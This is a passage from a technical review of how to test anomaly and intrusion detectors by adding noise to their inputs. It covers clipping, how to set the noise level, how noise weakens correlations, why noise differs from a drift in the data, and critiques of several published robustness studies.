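To simulate missing values, the tester deletes each value with probability p and lets the frozen preprocessing fill the gap, often with the training median. The noise level here is p, not ε. Even a small p affects most records when there are many features. With 40 features and p = 5%, 87% of records lose at least one value. Real outages usually remove all of one device's readings at once, so deleting whole blocks of values is often more realistic.

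### Counts, categories and derived features

Gaussian noise can turn a count of 3 connections into 3.07, a value no real record has, and a detector may react to the fraction itself. Zaro rounded these features back to whole numbers, but rounding can remove the noise. If a count has a standard deviation of 2, noise at ε = 0.05 has a standard deviation of 0.1, and after rounding only about one count in two million changes. At ε = 0.25 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 32% of the counts change. A detector that relies on small counts can look robust at low noise levels because its inputs barely changed.

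Categorical features need a different method, because adding noise to their numeric codes makes no sense. In network records, for example, TCP is protocol 6 and UDP is protocol 17, and the numbers between them belong to other protocols. The tester can instead replace each category, with probability p, with one drawn from the training data.

Some features are calculated from others, such as bytes per second, which is the number of bytes divided by the duration. Adding independent noise to all three breaks this relation. Zaro checked eight such relations, which held in every clean flow. At ε = 0.05, on average 74% to 81% of the disturbed flows violated a given relation. When he recalculated the dependent features after each disturbance, detection rates hardly changed. However, his models were classifiers trained on labelled attacks, and an autoencoder trained only on consistent records might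 react more strongly. Testers should therefore disturb the basic measurements and recalculate the rest.

### Values that fall below zero

Suppose flow durations have a standard deviation of 4 seconds in the training data. With ε = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 second. A duration of 0.5 seconds becomes negative whenever the noise is below −0.5 seconds, which happens with probability Φ(−0.5) ≈ 31%.

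A network flow can't have a negative duration, so testers often clip negative values, setting them to zero. This creates an artificial spike at zero. Among noisy copies of the 0.5-second flow, 31% last exactly zero seconds, while only 19% last between zero and half a second.

The spike can be large in a whole dataset too, because traffic features are often heavily skewed. If nine flows in ten last 0.5 seconds and the tenth lasts 13.8 seconds, the standard deviation is 4 seconds. The few long flows raise the standard deviation, and with it the noise, which is then large compared with the durations of the short flows. No clean flow has a duration of zero, but after noise and clipping 28% of all flows do.

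Other repairs avoid the spike but change the average more. For the flow of 0.5 seconds, the results are:

| Treatment of negative values | Share below zero | Share exactly zero | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 31% | 0% | 0.50 s |
| Set them to zero | 0% | 31% | 0.70 s |
| Remove the minus sign | 0% | 0% | 0.90 s |
| Redraw until positive | 0% | 0% | 1.01 s |

*Should a Normal Imputation Model Be Modified to Impute Skewed Variables?* (2017) describes the same effects in statistical methods for filling in missing data. Both clipping and redrawing raise the mean and reduce the variance. The same problem occurs in differential privacy, where noise is added to published statistics to protect individuals. *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) traces the bias to the requirement that results be non-negative. *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative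 Mechanisms for Differential Privacy* (2021) proves that, with Laplace noise, no method of correcting the noisy value to be non-negative is unbiased for every true value. When the true value is zero, for example, any error in the corrected value must be upwards.

The spike can raise or lower the number of alarms. Clipped flows look ordinary if durations of zero are common in normal training data, but cause false alarms if such durations are rare. Bouke and colleagues cite an audit that found a duration of zero was enough to identify some kinds of attack in CICIDS-2017, a widely used intrusion dataset. A classifier trained on that dataset might label harmless flows as attacks if their durations have been clipped to zero.

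Multiplicative noise, x' = x(1 + w) with w drawn from N(0, 0.25²), almost never produces negative values. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.13 seconds for the flow of 0.5 seconds and about 3.5 seconds for the flow of 13.8 seconds. Across the dataset its standard deviation is 1.1 seconds, so the actual ε is 0.275, not 0.25. *Classification of Anomalies in Telecommunication Network KPI Time Series* (2023) uses multiplicative noise and notes the same mismatch between the chosen noise level and the level in the final data. Whatever the method, testers should report the share of values at zero before and after adding noise.

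### Choosing the noise level

Round values such as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 make studies easier to compare, but an operator cannot tell from them which level to expect. Where possible, ε should also correspond to a measured quantity.

Sensor error is the most direct basis for choosing ε. Suppose a temperature sensor has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and its readings in the training data have a standard deviation of 4 °C. Noise with the same standard deviation as the error has ε = 0.125. Because the training readings already contain that error, this noise simulates a rise in error from 0.5 to 0.71 °C. To simulate a doubling to 1 °C, the tester adds noise with a standard deviation of √(1² − 0.5²) = 0.87 °C, or ε = 0.22. Each sensor can have its own ε.

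Past data offer another basis. If a feature's standard deviation rises from σ to σ' between two months, independent noise reproduces the increase when

ε = √((σ'/σ)² − 1).

If the standard deviation of connections per minute rises from 40 to 44, a 10% increase, ε is 0.46. An ε of 0.1 corresponds to an increase of only 0.5%, so a test that stops at 0.1 covers less change in spread than many features might undergo in an ordinary month.

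Noise with a mean of zero cannot reproduce a change in a feature's average. The tester can at least match its size on a common scale, such as the population stability index (PSI). This index divides a feature's range into bins and compares the share of records in each bin before (p_b) and after (q_b) a change:

PSI = Σ_b (p_b − q_b) ln(p_b/q_b).

The tester calculates the PSI between successive past months, then raises ε until the PSI between the clean and noisy test data matches it. For a normally distributed feature and very fine bins, shifting the mean by δ standard deviations gives a PSI of δ², and adding noise gives ε⁴/(2(1 + ε²)). Many banks treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant change. A mean shift of 0.45 standard deviations reaches that limit, but noise must reach ε = 0.93 to do so. At ε = 0.25 the PSI is about 0.002, the same as for a mean shift of 0.04 standard deviations.

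Other distributions can give very different results. In the fraud experiment in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, the limit for feature drift came from smaller windows within the first month. Without added noise, drift in the five later months never exceeded a quarter of that limit. The mildest noise tested, 0.3 standard deviations on three features, pushed drift past the limit and beyond anything in the recorded history. A tester would not have known this from ε alone.

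Extreme values can also distort σ_j. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising* scales its added disturbances by the median absolute deviation (the median distance of values from their median), which outliers affect less. But this measure is zero whenever more than half of the values are identical, as with the flow durations above.

Zhou and colleagues tested noise of up to one standard deviation, because existing checks on the device might easily catch larger errors. The grid should also include enough small values to show where the decline begins, as well as ε = 0 with all rounding and clipping in place. If the result at ε = 0 differs from the result on clean data, the rounding or clipping is changing the data even without noise.

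### Repetition and plots

*Noise Robust One-Class Intrusion Detection on Dynamic Graphs* (2025) draws new noise five times for each noise level and each day of data, and reports the mean and standard deviation. With five runs, a 95% interval for the mean is the mean ± 1.24s, where s is the standard deviation across runs. Reusing the same random draws at every level, multiplied by ε, makes the curves smoother, and reusing them for every detector makes the comparison fairer.

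Redrawing the noise for the same trained model captures only part of the uncertainty. On a large test set, the results may barely vary between draws, but retraining the detector could change them a great deal. Zaro therefore changed the data split, the training sample and the model's starting values with each seed. In a separate test on botnet traffic that was absent from training, one of his models detected 88% of the flows with one seed and none with the other four.

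A small number of anomalies also limits how precisely recall can be measured, however many times the tester redraws the noise. With 100 anomalies and a recall of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points. Comparing results on the same anomalies with and without noise helps. Zaro used McNemar's test, which counts only the inputs whose outcome changes. If noise causes a detector to miss 12 anomalies it had caught and catch 2 it had missed, the test gives a p-value of 0.013, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

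The main plot should show recall and the false-alarm rate at the frozen threshold. It helps to convert the false-alarm rate into alarms per day. The area under the ROC curve should appear beside them as a separate check on the detector's ranking. Zhou and colleagues also count the decisions that change when they add noise. Counting them doesn't require labels, but new alarms should be counted separately from lost ones.

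### Common mistakes

The shape of the curves often reveals an error in the test itself.

| Mistake | Typical symptom |
|---|---|
| Choosing a new threshold on the noisy data | The false-alarm rate stays almost constant at every ε |
| Taking σ_j from the test set | Results at the same ε change when the mix of test records changes |
| Using a single seed | The curve is jagged, or the order of detectors changes on a second run |
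| Reporting only F1 | The curve is flat or rising while recall or precision falls |
| Using the same noise in training and testing | Performance holds up to the training noise level, then drops |

Taking σ_j from the test set can change the noise considerably. Suppose normal minutes average 200 connections with a standard deviation of 40, and 1% of the test minutes are attacks with about 1,200 connections. The attacks raise the test set's standard deviation to about 107. At ε = 0.1, the tester then adds noise of 10.7 connections instead of 4.

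Weighted F1, an average over the normal and attack classes, can hide a large drop in recall when most inputs are normal. On CICIDS-2017, Bouke and colleagues found that noise at ε = 0.05 cut recall from 99% to 52%, while weighted F1 fell only from 0.97 to 0.86. F1 can also rise with the noise level, as it did for one of the pancreas monitors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the noise triggered many new alarms, which raised a low recall but lowered precision.

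Training on noisy copies of the data is a legitimate way to make a model more stable, but a test with the same kind of noise then measures performance on familiar data. A developer who trains with noise should therefore report its type and level, and also test with other types and higher levels. The number of copies can also matter. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing*, a classifier gave unstable answers on one dataset until the developers increased the noisy copies of each training record from two to four.

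## What added noise changes in the data

Independent noise widens each feature's distribution, leaves its mean unchanged and weakens the correlations between features. It also makes the label harder to infer from the recorded values. These effects determine which detectors do badly in a noise test and which kinds of drift the test can simulate.

### Wider distributions and weaker correlations

Adding independent, zero-mean noise with standard deviation εσ to a feature with standard deviation σ raises the feature's standard deviation to σ√(1 + ε²), because the variances add. The mean stays the same unless the tester clips the results.

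The covariance of two features also stays the same, because the errors are unrelated to each other and to the data. Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. With equal noise on two standardised features, it therefore falls from ρ to

ρ' = ρ / (1 + ε²).

*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) gives the version of the formula for unequal noise, which dates back to Charles Spearman in 1904. In the paper's simulation of three metabolites, an error variance of about 15% of the natural variance (ε = 0.39) lowered correlations below 0.6, a common cut-off for treating two metabolites as related.

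The table shows how added noise affects two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, such as connections opened and distinct addresses contacted on the office network. The limits in the last two columns are three standard deviations either side of the mean, using the standard deviation of the clean data.

| ε | Standard deviation of each feature | Correlation | One feature outside its limits | Difference between the features outside its limits |
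|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.28% | 0.42% |
| 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.36% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.73% | 11% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.45 | 3.4% | 37% |

The features normally move together, so the difference between them is much more sensitive to noise. Its standard deviation is only 0.45 in the clean data and rises to 0.84 with noise at ε = 0.5. A detector that has learned how features move together, as many autoencoders do, can therefore raise far more alarms in a noise test than one that checks each feature separately.

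Noise also blurs the shape of a distribution. *Measurement Error Models in Astronomy* (2011) describes the noisy distribution as the convolution of the true distribution with the error distribution, and shows large errors merging two separate peaks into one. Suppose half the devices on the network average 160 connections a minute and the other half 240, each with a standard deviation of 10. The overall standard deviation is 41, so noise at ε = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 21, twice that of either group. Adding this noise raises the share of records between 190 and 210 connections from 0.13% to 8%. A density model trained on the original data would assign this range a very low density, so it may raise alarms on many of these records.

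Real measurement errors are often shared between features. Saccenti and colleagues give the example of a mistake in preparing a sample, which affects every later measurement of it. If the errors on two features have a correlation of r, then

ρ' = (ρ + ε²r) / (1 + ε²).

*Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data* (2007) states that errors correlated in the same direction as the data cause a spurious increase in correlation. By this formula, the increase is relative to independent noise of the same size, and the correlation exceeds its original value, ρ, only when the noise correlation, r, is greater than ρ. When the noise has half the standard deviation of the data (ε = 0.5), a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.82 if r = 0.5 and rises to 0.92 if r = 1.

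Noise can even create an apparent relation between variables. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) examines three variables in which the middle one fully explains the link between the other two. For example, the number of logins might affect the bytes sent only through the number of connections, with a correlation of 0.9 between each neighbouring pair. After accounting for connections, the correlation between logins and bytes is zero. Adding noise at ε = 0.5 to connections alone raises this partial correlation to 0.46. A detector that predicts bytes from connections can therefore safely ignore logins only before the noise is added.

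A model trained on the noisy data could adjust. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) explains that as the measurement error in one feature grows, the model attributes that feature's effect to related features. The detector in a noise test cannot adjust this way because the tester has frozen it.

### Repeated readings

Averaging over 100 readings shrinks independent noise of 0.5σ to 0.5σ/√100 = 0.05σ, while a mean shift of 0.5σ remains 0.5σ.

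If the clean readings are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1σ, which the noise raises to 0.112σ. A detector might raise an alarm when the average is more than 0.3σ, or three clean standard deviations, above its usual value. The noise would increase its false-alarm rate from 0.13% to 0.36%, but the shift would increase it to 98%.

By contrast, a detector that scores the change from one reading to the next is affected more by added noise than by a lasting mean shift. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.9, independent noise at ε = 0.5 reduces it to 0.72, by the same formula as for two features. The share of changes outside the old limits rises from 0.27% to 11%. A lasting mean shift affects only the single change where it begins. A noise test can therefore make an averaging detector look robust even though a modest mean shift would severely degrade its performance.

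### A worked comparison with a mean shift

Suppose a detector scores each record by its squared distance from the training mean,

s = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₂₀²,

where the z's are 20 independent, standardised features with normal distributions. For clean normal records, s follows a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom. A frozen threshold of 37.57 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Noise at ε = 0.5 multiplies the variance of every feature by 1.25. The false-alarm rate is then 6.9%, the probability that a chi-squared variable with 20 degrees of freedom exceeds 37.57/1.25 = 30.05. If every feature's mean instead shifts by 0.5σ, s follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with noncentrality 20 × 0.5² = 5, and the rate is 6.5%. The rates are close because both changes raise the average score from 20 to 25.

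The shift and the added noise need different remedies. An operator can correct for the shift by estimating the new means from recent data and subtracting them, which returns the false-alarm rate to 1%. The same correction leaves the rate at 6.9% after the noise is added, because the noise did not change the means.

Dividing by the new standard deviations would bring the rate back to 1% after the noise too, but the detector would miss more anomalies. In clean data, it catches 72% of anomalies whose average lies 5 standard deviations from the training mean, or about 1.1 in each feature, and whose spread is the same as that of normal records. With noise, it catches 82% of them under the old scaling, because noise raises their scores as well, but only 56% under the new scaling.

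The similarity between noise and a shift also depends on the features being independent. Suppose they form ten pairs, each with a correlation of 0.9, and the detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations. The threshold and the clean false-alarm rate are the same as before.

| Change in the data | False-alarm rate, independent features | False-alarm rate, correlated pairs |
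|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Independent noise at ε = 0.5 | 6.9% | 67% |
| Every feature rises by 0.5σ | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| In each pair, one feature rises by 0.5σ and the other falls by 0.5σ | 6.5% | 99% |

When both features in a pair rise together, the change looks like ordinary variation, so the detector raises few alarms, but moving them apart breaks the relation the detector has learned. Independent noise also breaks this relation, but in a different random way for each record. No single value of ε therefore corresponds to a mean shift of 0.5σ. To choose a matching ε, a tester would need to know the correlations and the direction of the shift.

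### Noise changes more than P(X)

Testers often describe added noise with unchanged labels as a change in P(X) alone. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) includes "Covariate shift due to Gaussian noise" among its simulated shifts. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) classes Gaussian noise from faulty sensors as covariate shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* raised the noise to 2 standard deviations in its fraud experiment and described the decision boundary as stable.

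This is correct for the original, noise-free input X. Noise does not change whether a transaction was fraudulent, so P(Y|X) stays the same. But the detector receives the noisy input X', and P(Y|X') is generally different:

P(Y = 1 | X' = x') = E[P(Y = 1 | X) | X' = x'].

The probability of an anomaly at a noisy value is an average over all the clean values that could have produced that noisy value, so it mixes inputs that were probably normal with inputs that were probably anomalous. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) points out that when the label is a fixed function of the clean inputs, the best prediction from noisy inputs depends on the distribution of the clean inputs, but the best prediction from clean inputs does not.

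For a simple example, take one feature and two equally likely classes, normal inputs from N(0,1) and anomalies from N(3,1). The log-odds that an input x is an anomaly are

log [P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x)] = 3x − 4.5.

Adding noise with a variance of 1 turns the classes into N(0,2) and N(3,2), and the log-odds become 1.5x − 2.25, with half the original slope. A noisy input of 3 has a 90.5% probability of being an anomaly, compared with 98.9% for a clean input of 3. The best possible threshold misclassifies 14% of inputs, up from 7%. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026) describes the same weakening in regression, where noise in an input makes its relation to the outcome look flatter.

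In this example the boundary between the classes stays at 1.5, but only because the classes are equally common. If anomalies make up 1% of inputs, adding noise moves the boundary from 3.0 to 4.6. An input of 3.5 has an 80% probability of being an anomaly without noise and 17% with it. For rare events such as fraud, the best decision boundary can therefore move a long way even though no label has changed.

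The noise seems to have had a small effect in the fraud experiment. In the third monitoring window, F1 was 0.146 with noise and 0.152 without it. The noise affected only three of the 52 monitored features, and the classifier was already weak.

A true covariate shift could produce the same input distribution as added noise. In the example with equally likely classes, suppose the inputs spread out in the same way because the devices' behavior became more variable, while P(Y|X) stayed the same. An input of 3 would still have a 98.9% probability of being an anomaly, compared with 90.5% under added noise. No monitor that uses only the inputs can distinguish the two cases.

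Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, distinguishes a change in the world from a change in the instrument. Choi considers cheap air-quality sensors that respond the same way to a given pollutant concentration and weather while concentrations change. Predictions based on a stable sensor's readings can still change. In one of Choi's examples, the reading is twice the outcome plus an error, and both the outcome and the error have a variance of 1. If the average outcome rises from 0 to 1, the best estimate of the outcome for a reading of 2 rises from 0.8 to 1.

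Added noise leaves the outcomes unchanged but makes the measurements less accurate. Choi lists sensor ageing and recalibration among the changes that can break the assumption of a stable sensor. A noise test is most realistic when it simulates this kind of change. It cannot isolate a change in the labels, unlike the simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), which leaves the input distribution unchanged.

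### New behaviour

Every record in a noise test is an old record with an error added. If no employee made video calls in March, the noisy March data contain no video calls either. The test also contains no new attack technique and no newly banned remote-access tool.

Noise is unlikely to reproduce even a simple coordinated change. In the 20-feature example, a shift of 0.5σ in every feature moves a record by 2.2 standard deviations in one direction. Noise at ε = 0.5 moves records by a similar distance on average, but in random directions, so only about one record in 260,000 moves as far in the direction of the shift.

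By contrast, *Random Partitioning Forest for Point-Wise and Collective Anomaly Detection* (2020) simulates drift by moving the whole cloud of normal data to a new position. This directly represents a change in normal behaviour, which is how the paper defines drift.

### When noise is itself an anomaly

An image classifier should give a noisy photograph of a cat the same label as a clear one. The correct output is less obvious for an anomaly detector, because an unusually noisy sensor may be the fault an operator wants to find.

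*RAMSeS* (Abdelmaksoud, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaussian noise to create synthetic anomalies. The system chooses among anomaly detectors for a given time series, partly by testing them on altered data. One test injects points equal in number to 10% of the test data, using noise with a standard deviation of sσ, where σ is the feature's local standard deviation and s is a random number between 0.95 and 1.05. The researchers label an injected point anomalous if s is greater than 1 and normal otherwise.

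Noise with s = 0.99 and noise with s = 1.01 therefore have opposite labels, although they are almost indistinguishable. This makes the labels a weak basis for ranking detectors. Even a detector given the noise separately from the original data would have an area under the ROC curve on these points of at most about 0.52 with one feature, and at most about 0.62 with 38 features, the number in one of the researchers' datasets.

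In another test, Abdelmaksoud and colleagues use a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial data and the other tries to recognise it. The test inserts isolated borderline points into the series, some labelled normal and some anomalous. They say this mimics realistic drifts, but concept drift would also change the normal data around those points.

In a water pump example, the combined ranking from these two tests and a third with random noise favoured a detector based on the local outlier factor. The pump then failed, and the flow dropped from 32 to 3.2 litres per minute. The chosen detector had an F1 of 0.52, while a combination of four detectors had 0.87. The first test had varied the flow only between 31 and 33 litres per minute, so it gave little indication of how the detector would respond to such a large drop.

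Commercial software also treats noise as an anomaly. *Inject Synthetic Anomalies*, a MathWorks guide to a MATLAB add-on, lists noise and drift as separate anomaly types, alongside bias and point outliers. The user chooses the mean and standard deviation of the noise and adds it to part of a healthy series, and the software marks the altered readings as anomalous.

MathWorks' *Use Synthetic Anomalies to Help Validate Anomaly Detector Models* adds noise with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3. An Isolation Forest flags it, which MathWorks counts as a successful detection. Because the mean is not zero, the detector may have reacted to the signal's higher level rather than its greater spread.

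The drift type in this software also differs from lasting concept drift. According to MathWorks' *DriftAnomaly*, it adds a linear, quadratic or exponential trend within a chosen window. In the illustration, the signal rises for ten readings and then drops abruptly back to normal. A slowly failing sensor might produce such a trend until somebody resets it, but after a permanent change in normal behaviour the signal would not return to its old level.

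Researchers also disagree about whether a change in variance is an anomaly or drift. *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert* (2026) treats it as an anomaly and simulates it by multiplying deviations from the mean by 2 or 2.5 from some point onwards. *Revealing the temporal dynamics of antibiotic anomalies in the infant gut microbiome* (2025) labels added noise, changes in trend and changes in volatility as anomalies. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* defines drift as a difference in distribution between historical and new data, and a lasting change in variance fits that definition.

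The labelling rule can reverse the result of a test. In the example with 20 independent features, a detector raises about 690 alarms on 10,000 normal records with noise at ε = 0.5. If the noise is labelled harmless, the false-alarm rate is 6.9%. If it is labelled a fault, the alarms are correct detections, but recall is only 6.9%. With correlated pairs, the Mahalanobis detector raises about 6,700 alarms, so it does much worse under the first rule and much better under the second.

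Testers should therefore decide before the test which noise an operator would want to know about. For a temperature sensor that the manufacturer rates as accurate to within 1 °C, they might treat errors inside that range as normal and errors above 3 °C as faults. They could report alarms on errors between 1 °C and 3 °C separately, without counting them as right or wrong.

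## Results of published noise tests

Researchers usually present the injected noise as measurement error, though some present it as drift. The results depend so heavily on the dataset, noise type and performance metric that a detector can look robust in one test and fail in another. Several of the tested models are classifiers trained on labelled attacks or hazards, and these classifiers can respond to noise differently from detectors trained only on normal data.

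### Gaussian noise on network traffic

Bouke and colleagues tested LightGBM, a classifier made of many decision trees, on four intrusion datasets. The classifier used 7 to 12 features, most of them entropies that measure how varied the traffic within a connection is. They added noise at ε = 0.05 to 0.25 to simulate sensor degradation or measurement error.

The table compares the clean results with those at ε = 0.25. The last column gives the weighted F1 of a classifier that never raises an alarm, calculated from each dataset's share of attacks.

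| Dataset | Weighted F1 | Recall | Area under the ROC curve | Weighted F1 with no alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.978 → 0.813 | 0.977 → 0.742 | 0.997 → 0.900 | 0.26 |
| CICIDS-2017 | 0.965 → 0.786 | 0.986 → 0.360 | 0.996 → 0.663 | 0.72 |
| CICIDS-2018 | 0.719 → 0.597 | 0.382 → 0.312 | 0.667 → 0.497 | 0.60 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.989 → 0.943 | 0.989 → 0.790 | 0.999 → 0.964 | 0.89 |

Much of the damage occurred at the lowest noise level. On NSL-KDD, recall was already down to 0.839 at ε = 0.05.

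The classifier's recall fell by similar amounts on the two datasets, 0.20 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.24 on NSL-KDD. Weighted F1 fell by only 0.05 on UNSW-NB15, compared with 0.17 on NSL-KDD, which makes the classifier look far more robust on UNSW-NB15. About 93% of the flows in that dataset are harmless, so the missed attacks had little effect on weighted F1.

The CICIDS-2018 results are even more misleading. Recall fell to 0.234 at ε = 0.05, then rose to 0.312 at ε = 0.25, even though the area under the ROC curve was by then no better than chance. The weighted F1 implies a false-alarm rate of about 30%, up from 13% on clean data, so the classifier flagged harmless flows at almost the same rate as attacks.

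Bouke and colleagues conclude that the classifier depends on fine differences in feature values on both CICIDS datasets, and they decline to claim that it is robust to measurement noise on either. For example, one feature compares packet sizes in the two directions of a connection and can't exceed 0.693. In CICIDS-2017, 99.6% of port-scan flows have values within 0.001 of that maximum. Noise at ε = 0.05 would typically move these values by roughly 0.01, enough to defeat any rule that relies on values at the maximum.

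*Network Intrusion Detection Method Based on FCWGAN and BiLSTM* reaches a more favourable conclusion about a neural network tested on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. Gaussian noise changed the network's accuracy by no more than 1.5%, which the paper cites as evidence of strong robustness. But accuracy is a poor measure of robustness when attacks are rare. In the UNSW-NB15 sample that Bouke and colleagues used, missing another fifth of the attacks would lower accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

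A loss in accuracy can also look small because only a small share of the records are noisy. *Voltage faults diagnosis for lithium-ion batteries in electric vehicles* describes a test meant to represent real-world interference. The experimenters added strong noise, with a standard deviation of half the normalised data range, to 10% of the normal samples and none of the faulty ones. For abrupt faults, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 99.8%. If the extra errors all came from noisy samples, the model misjudged at least another 1% of those samples, ten times the overall loss. Because the faulty samples had no added noise, the test also doesn't show whether noise hides faults.

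### Seven types of noise on sensor data

*Robustness and Performance Comparison of Generative AI Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Park and Min, 2025) compares three neural networks that learn normal behaviour from series of measurements. AnomalyTransformer measures how strongly each reading is associated with others in the series. TranAD and USAD reconstruct their input and use adversarial training, in which parts of the model are trained with opposing objectives.

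The researchers trained all three on clean data from the Server Machine Dataset (SMD), which has 38 measurements per server, then tested them on SMD and three datasets from other systems. SMAP and MSL contain NASA spacecraft telemetry, and SWaT contains data from a water-treatment testbed under cyber-attack.

Park and Min describe the noise as sensor malfunctions, communication failures and environmental disturbances. They used Gaussian noise, brief spikes, missing blocks, readings stuck at one value and a gradual change of scale, as well as two mixtures. The change of scale, which they call "scaling drift", represents a sensor losing its calibration, not a change in the monitored system.

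On SMD, the five single types of noise reduced F1 by an average of 69% for AnomalyTransformer and 72% for USAD. On SWaT, the three models' average losses ranged from about 34% to 42%, and the worst single loss was 84%. The researchers call SMAP and MSL relatively stable, with changes within about 10% in either direction, but they also report an average loss of 23% for USAD on SMAP.

The small changes on the spacecraft data are weak evidence of robustness, because the models already performed poorly on it before noise was added. To fit data from other systems into the models' 38 inputs, Park and Min filled missing channels with zeros and cut surplus ones. TranAD lost only about 5% on SMAP, but its area under the ROC curve was 0.438, which is worse than chance. On SWaT, all three models had an F1 below 0.12 even without noise. Since 12% of SWaT's readings are anomalous, raising an alarm on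 every window would give an F1 of at least 0.21.

Park and Min also conclude that the choice of threshold can change which model appears most robust. For the main comparison, they estimated a new threshold for each test condition, which can compensate for part of the noise. With a frozen threshold, F1 was often close to zero on SMAP and MSL. When they estimated the threshold from the test data alone, AnomalyTransformer's F1 on clean SMD data was 0.325, compared with at most 0.25 in the main comparison.

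The type of noise changes the ranking too. Under the strongest spikes, AnomalyTransformer and TranAD fell below an F1 of 0.10, while USAD kept 0.21. Yet USAD had the largest average loss on SMD. Gaussian noise did little harm to any of the three, but its standard deviation was at most 0.10 relative to the signal's size. The spikes were designed to be large, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of noise type from that of noise strength.

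The averages on SMD are also hard to reconcile with the results for individual noise types. USAD's F1 was at most 0.25 on clean data and stayed at about 0.21 or higher under the strongest Gaussian noise, change of scale and spikes, a loss of at most 16% for each. Even if missing blocks and stuck readings had reduced F1 to zero, the average loss over the five types would be about 50%, not the reported 72%. The two sets of results therefore probably come from different settings, and the exact averages deserve little weight.

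### Point adjustment

A scoring practice called point adjustment can greatly change F1 scores for time series. An anomaly in a time series usually lasts for many consecutive readings. Under point adjustment, if a detector raises an alarm on any of these readings, the evaluator counts all of them as detected. The usual justification is that an operator needs only one alarm to start investigating.

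Random alarms score well under this practice. Suppose 100,000 readings contain ten anomalies of 500 readings each, and a detector raises an alarm on a random 1% of readings.

| Scoring | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading separately | 5% | 1% | 0.02 |
| With point adjustment | 84% | 99% | 0.91 |

A detector that flags each reading independently with 1% probability has a 1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3% chance of raising at least one alarm in a segment of 500 readings, so it receives credit for almost every anomaly of that length. Each false alarm still counts separately.

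Point adjustment can hide a large drop in detected readings during a noise test. A detector that flagged most of an anomaly may flag only one reading of it after the tester adds noise, but its adjusted recall stays the same. Noise can even raise adjusted recall by triggering scattered alarms, some of which happen to fall inside anomalies.

Park and Min calculate F1 on windows of 50 readings and do not mention point adjustment. Their low scores on clean SMD data, between 0.23 and 0.25 for the three main models, also suggest that they did not use it. The drops in F1 they report therefore apply to individual windows, and some of the affected detectors may still have raised at least one alarm during each anomaly. Park and Min also report an F1 that counts each anomaly as one unit. For USAD on clean MSL data, this score was 0.55, compared with 0.37 when calculated by window.

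Their labelling rule also makes the window score strict. A window counts as anomalous if it contains even one anomalous reading, and a new window starts at every reading. One isolated anomalous reading can therefore make up to 50 windows anomalous, and the detector has to flag all of them for full recall.

*STGAD*, which introduces a competing detector, reports that TranAD had an F1 of 0.98 on SMD with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 and 0.34 at σ = 0.25. The first score is about four times TranAD's score on clean data in Park and Min's comparison. These experiments added the noise during training, so they don't measure how well a detector trained on clean data performs when noise appears later.

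The results in *STGAD* also appear to involve point adjustment. At σ = 0.25 on SMAP, TranAD and three other methods all had an area under the ROC curve of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.57 or 0.58. A method that detected 40% of the anomalous readings with no false alarms would get these results if the area were calculated from its alarms instead of its scores. Four methods are unlikely to detect the same number of individual readings, but they could easily detect the same few long segments.

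### False events in a network graph

*Noise Robust One-Class Intrusion Detection on Dynamic Graphs* describes a different kind of noise test, in which the experimenters added false records without changing the real ones. Their detector treats a network as a graph, with devices as nodes and each traffic flow as an event between two of them. It keeps a memory of each device and updates it after every event. The detector is trained only on normal traffic, and it scores each event by how far the event lies from the centre of normal events in the model's internal representation.

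The experimenters used CIC-IDS2017, the same traffic collection as CICIDS-2017 above. They added false events to the test data at random times, between random pairs of devices and with random Gaussian features. They say such noise could come from attackers trying to conceal their activity or from faults in capturing, processing or storing traffic, but they do not present it as drift.

Another version predicts a variance for each event, treats events with high variance as probable noise, and looks for attacks among the rest. The table shows the average area under the ROC curve over five draws of noise. The percentage is the number of false events relative to normal ones, and false events count as harmless.

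| False events | Tuesday, original | Tuesday, new version | Thursday, original | Thursday, new version | Friday, original | Friday, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The original detector performed close to chance at 50% noise, while the new version lost little performance. On the Thursday data with 10% noise, the original had the higher average, but its standard deviation across draws was 0.10, so the difference means little. There are no results without noise, so the initial loss from adding noise is unknown.

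The false events seem to have made the original detector worse at separating attacks from genuine normal traffic, as well as giving it more records to rank. Its area on Friday fell from 0.83 to 0.56. If the percentages refer to normal events in the test set, the extra records alone could not have lowered it below 0.61. A likely reason for the worse separation is that the false events corrupted the detector's memory of the devices. Adding noise to the features of separate records would not reveal this weakness.

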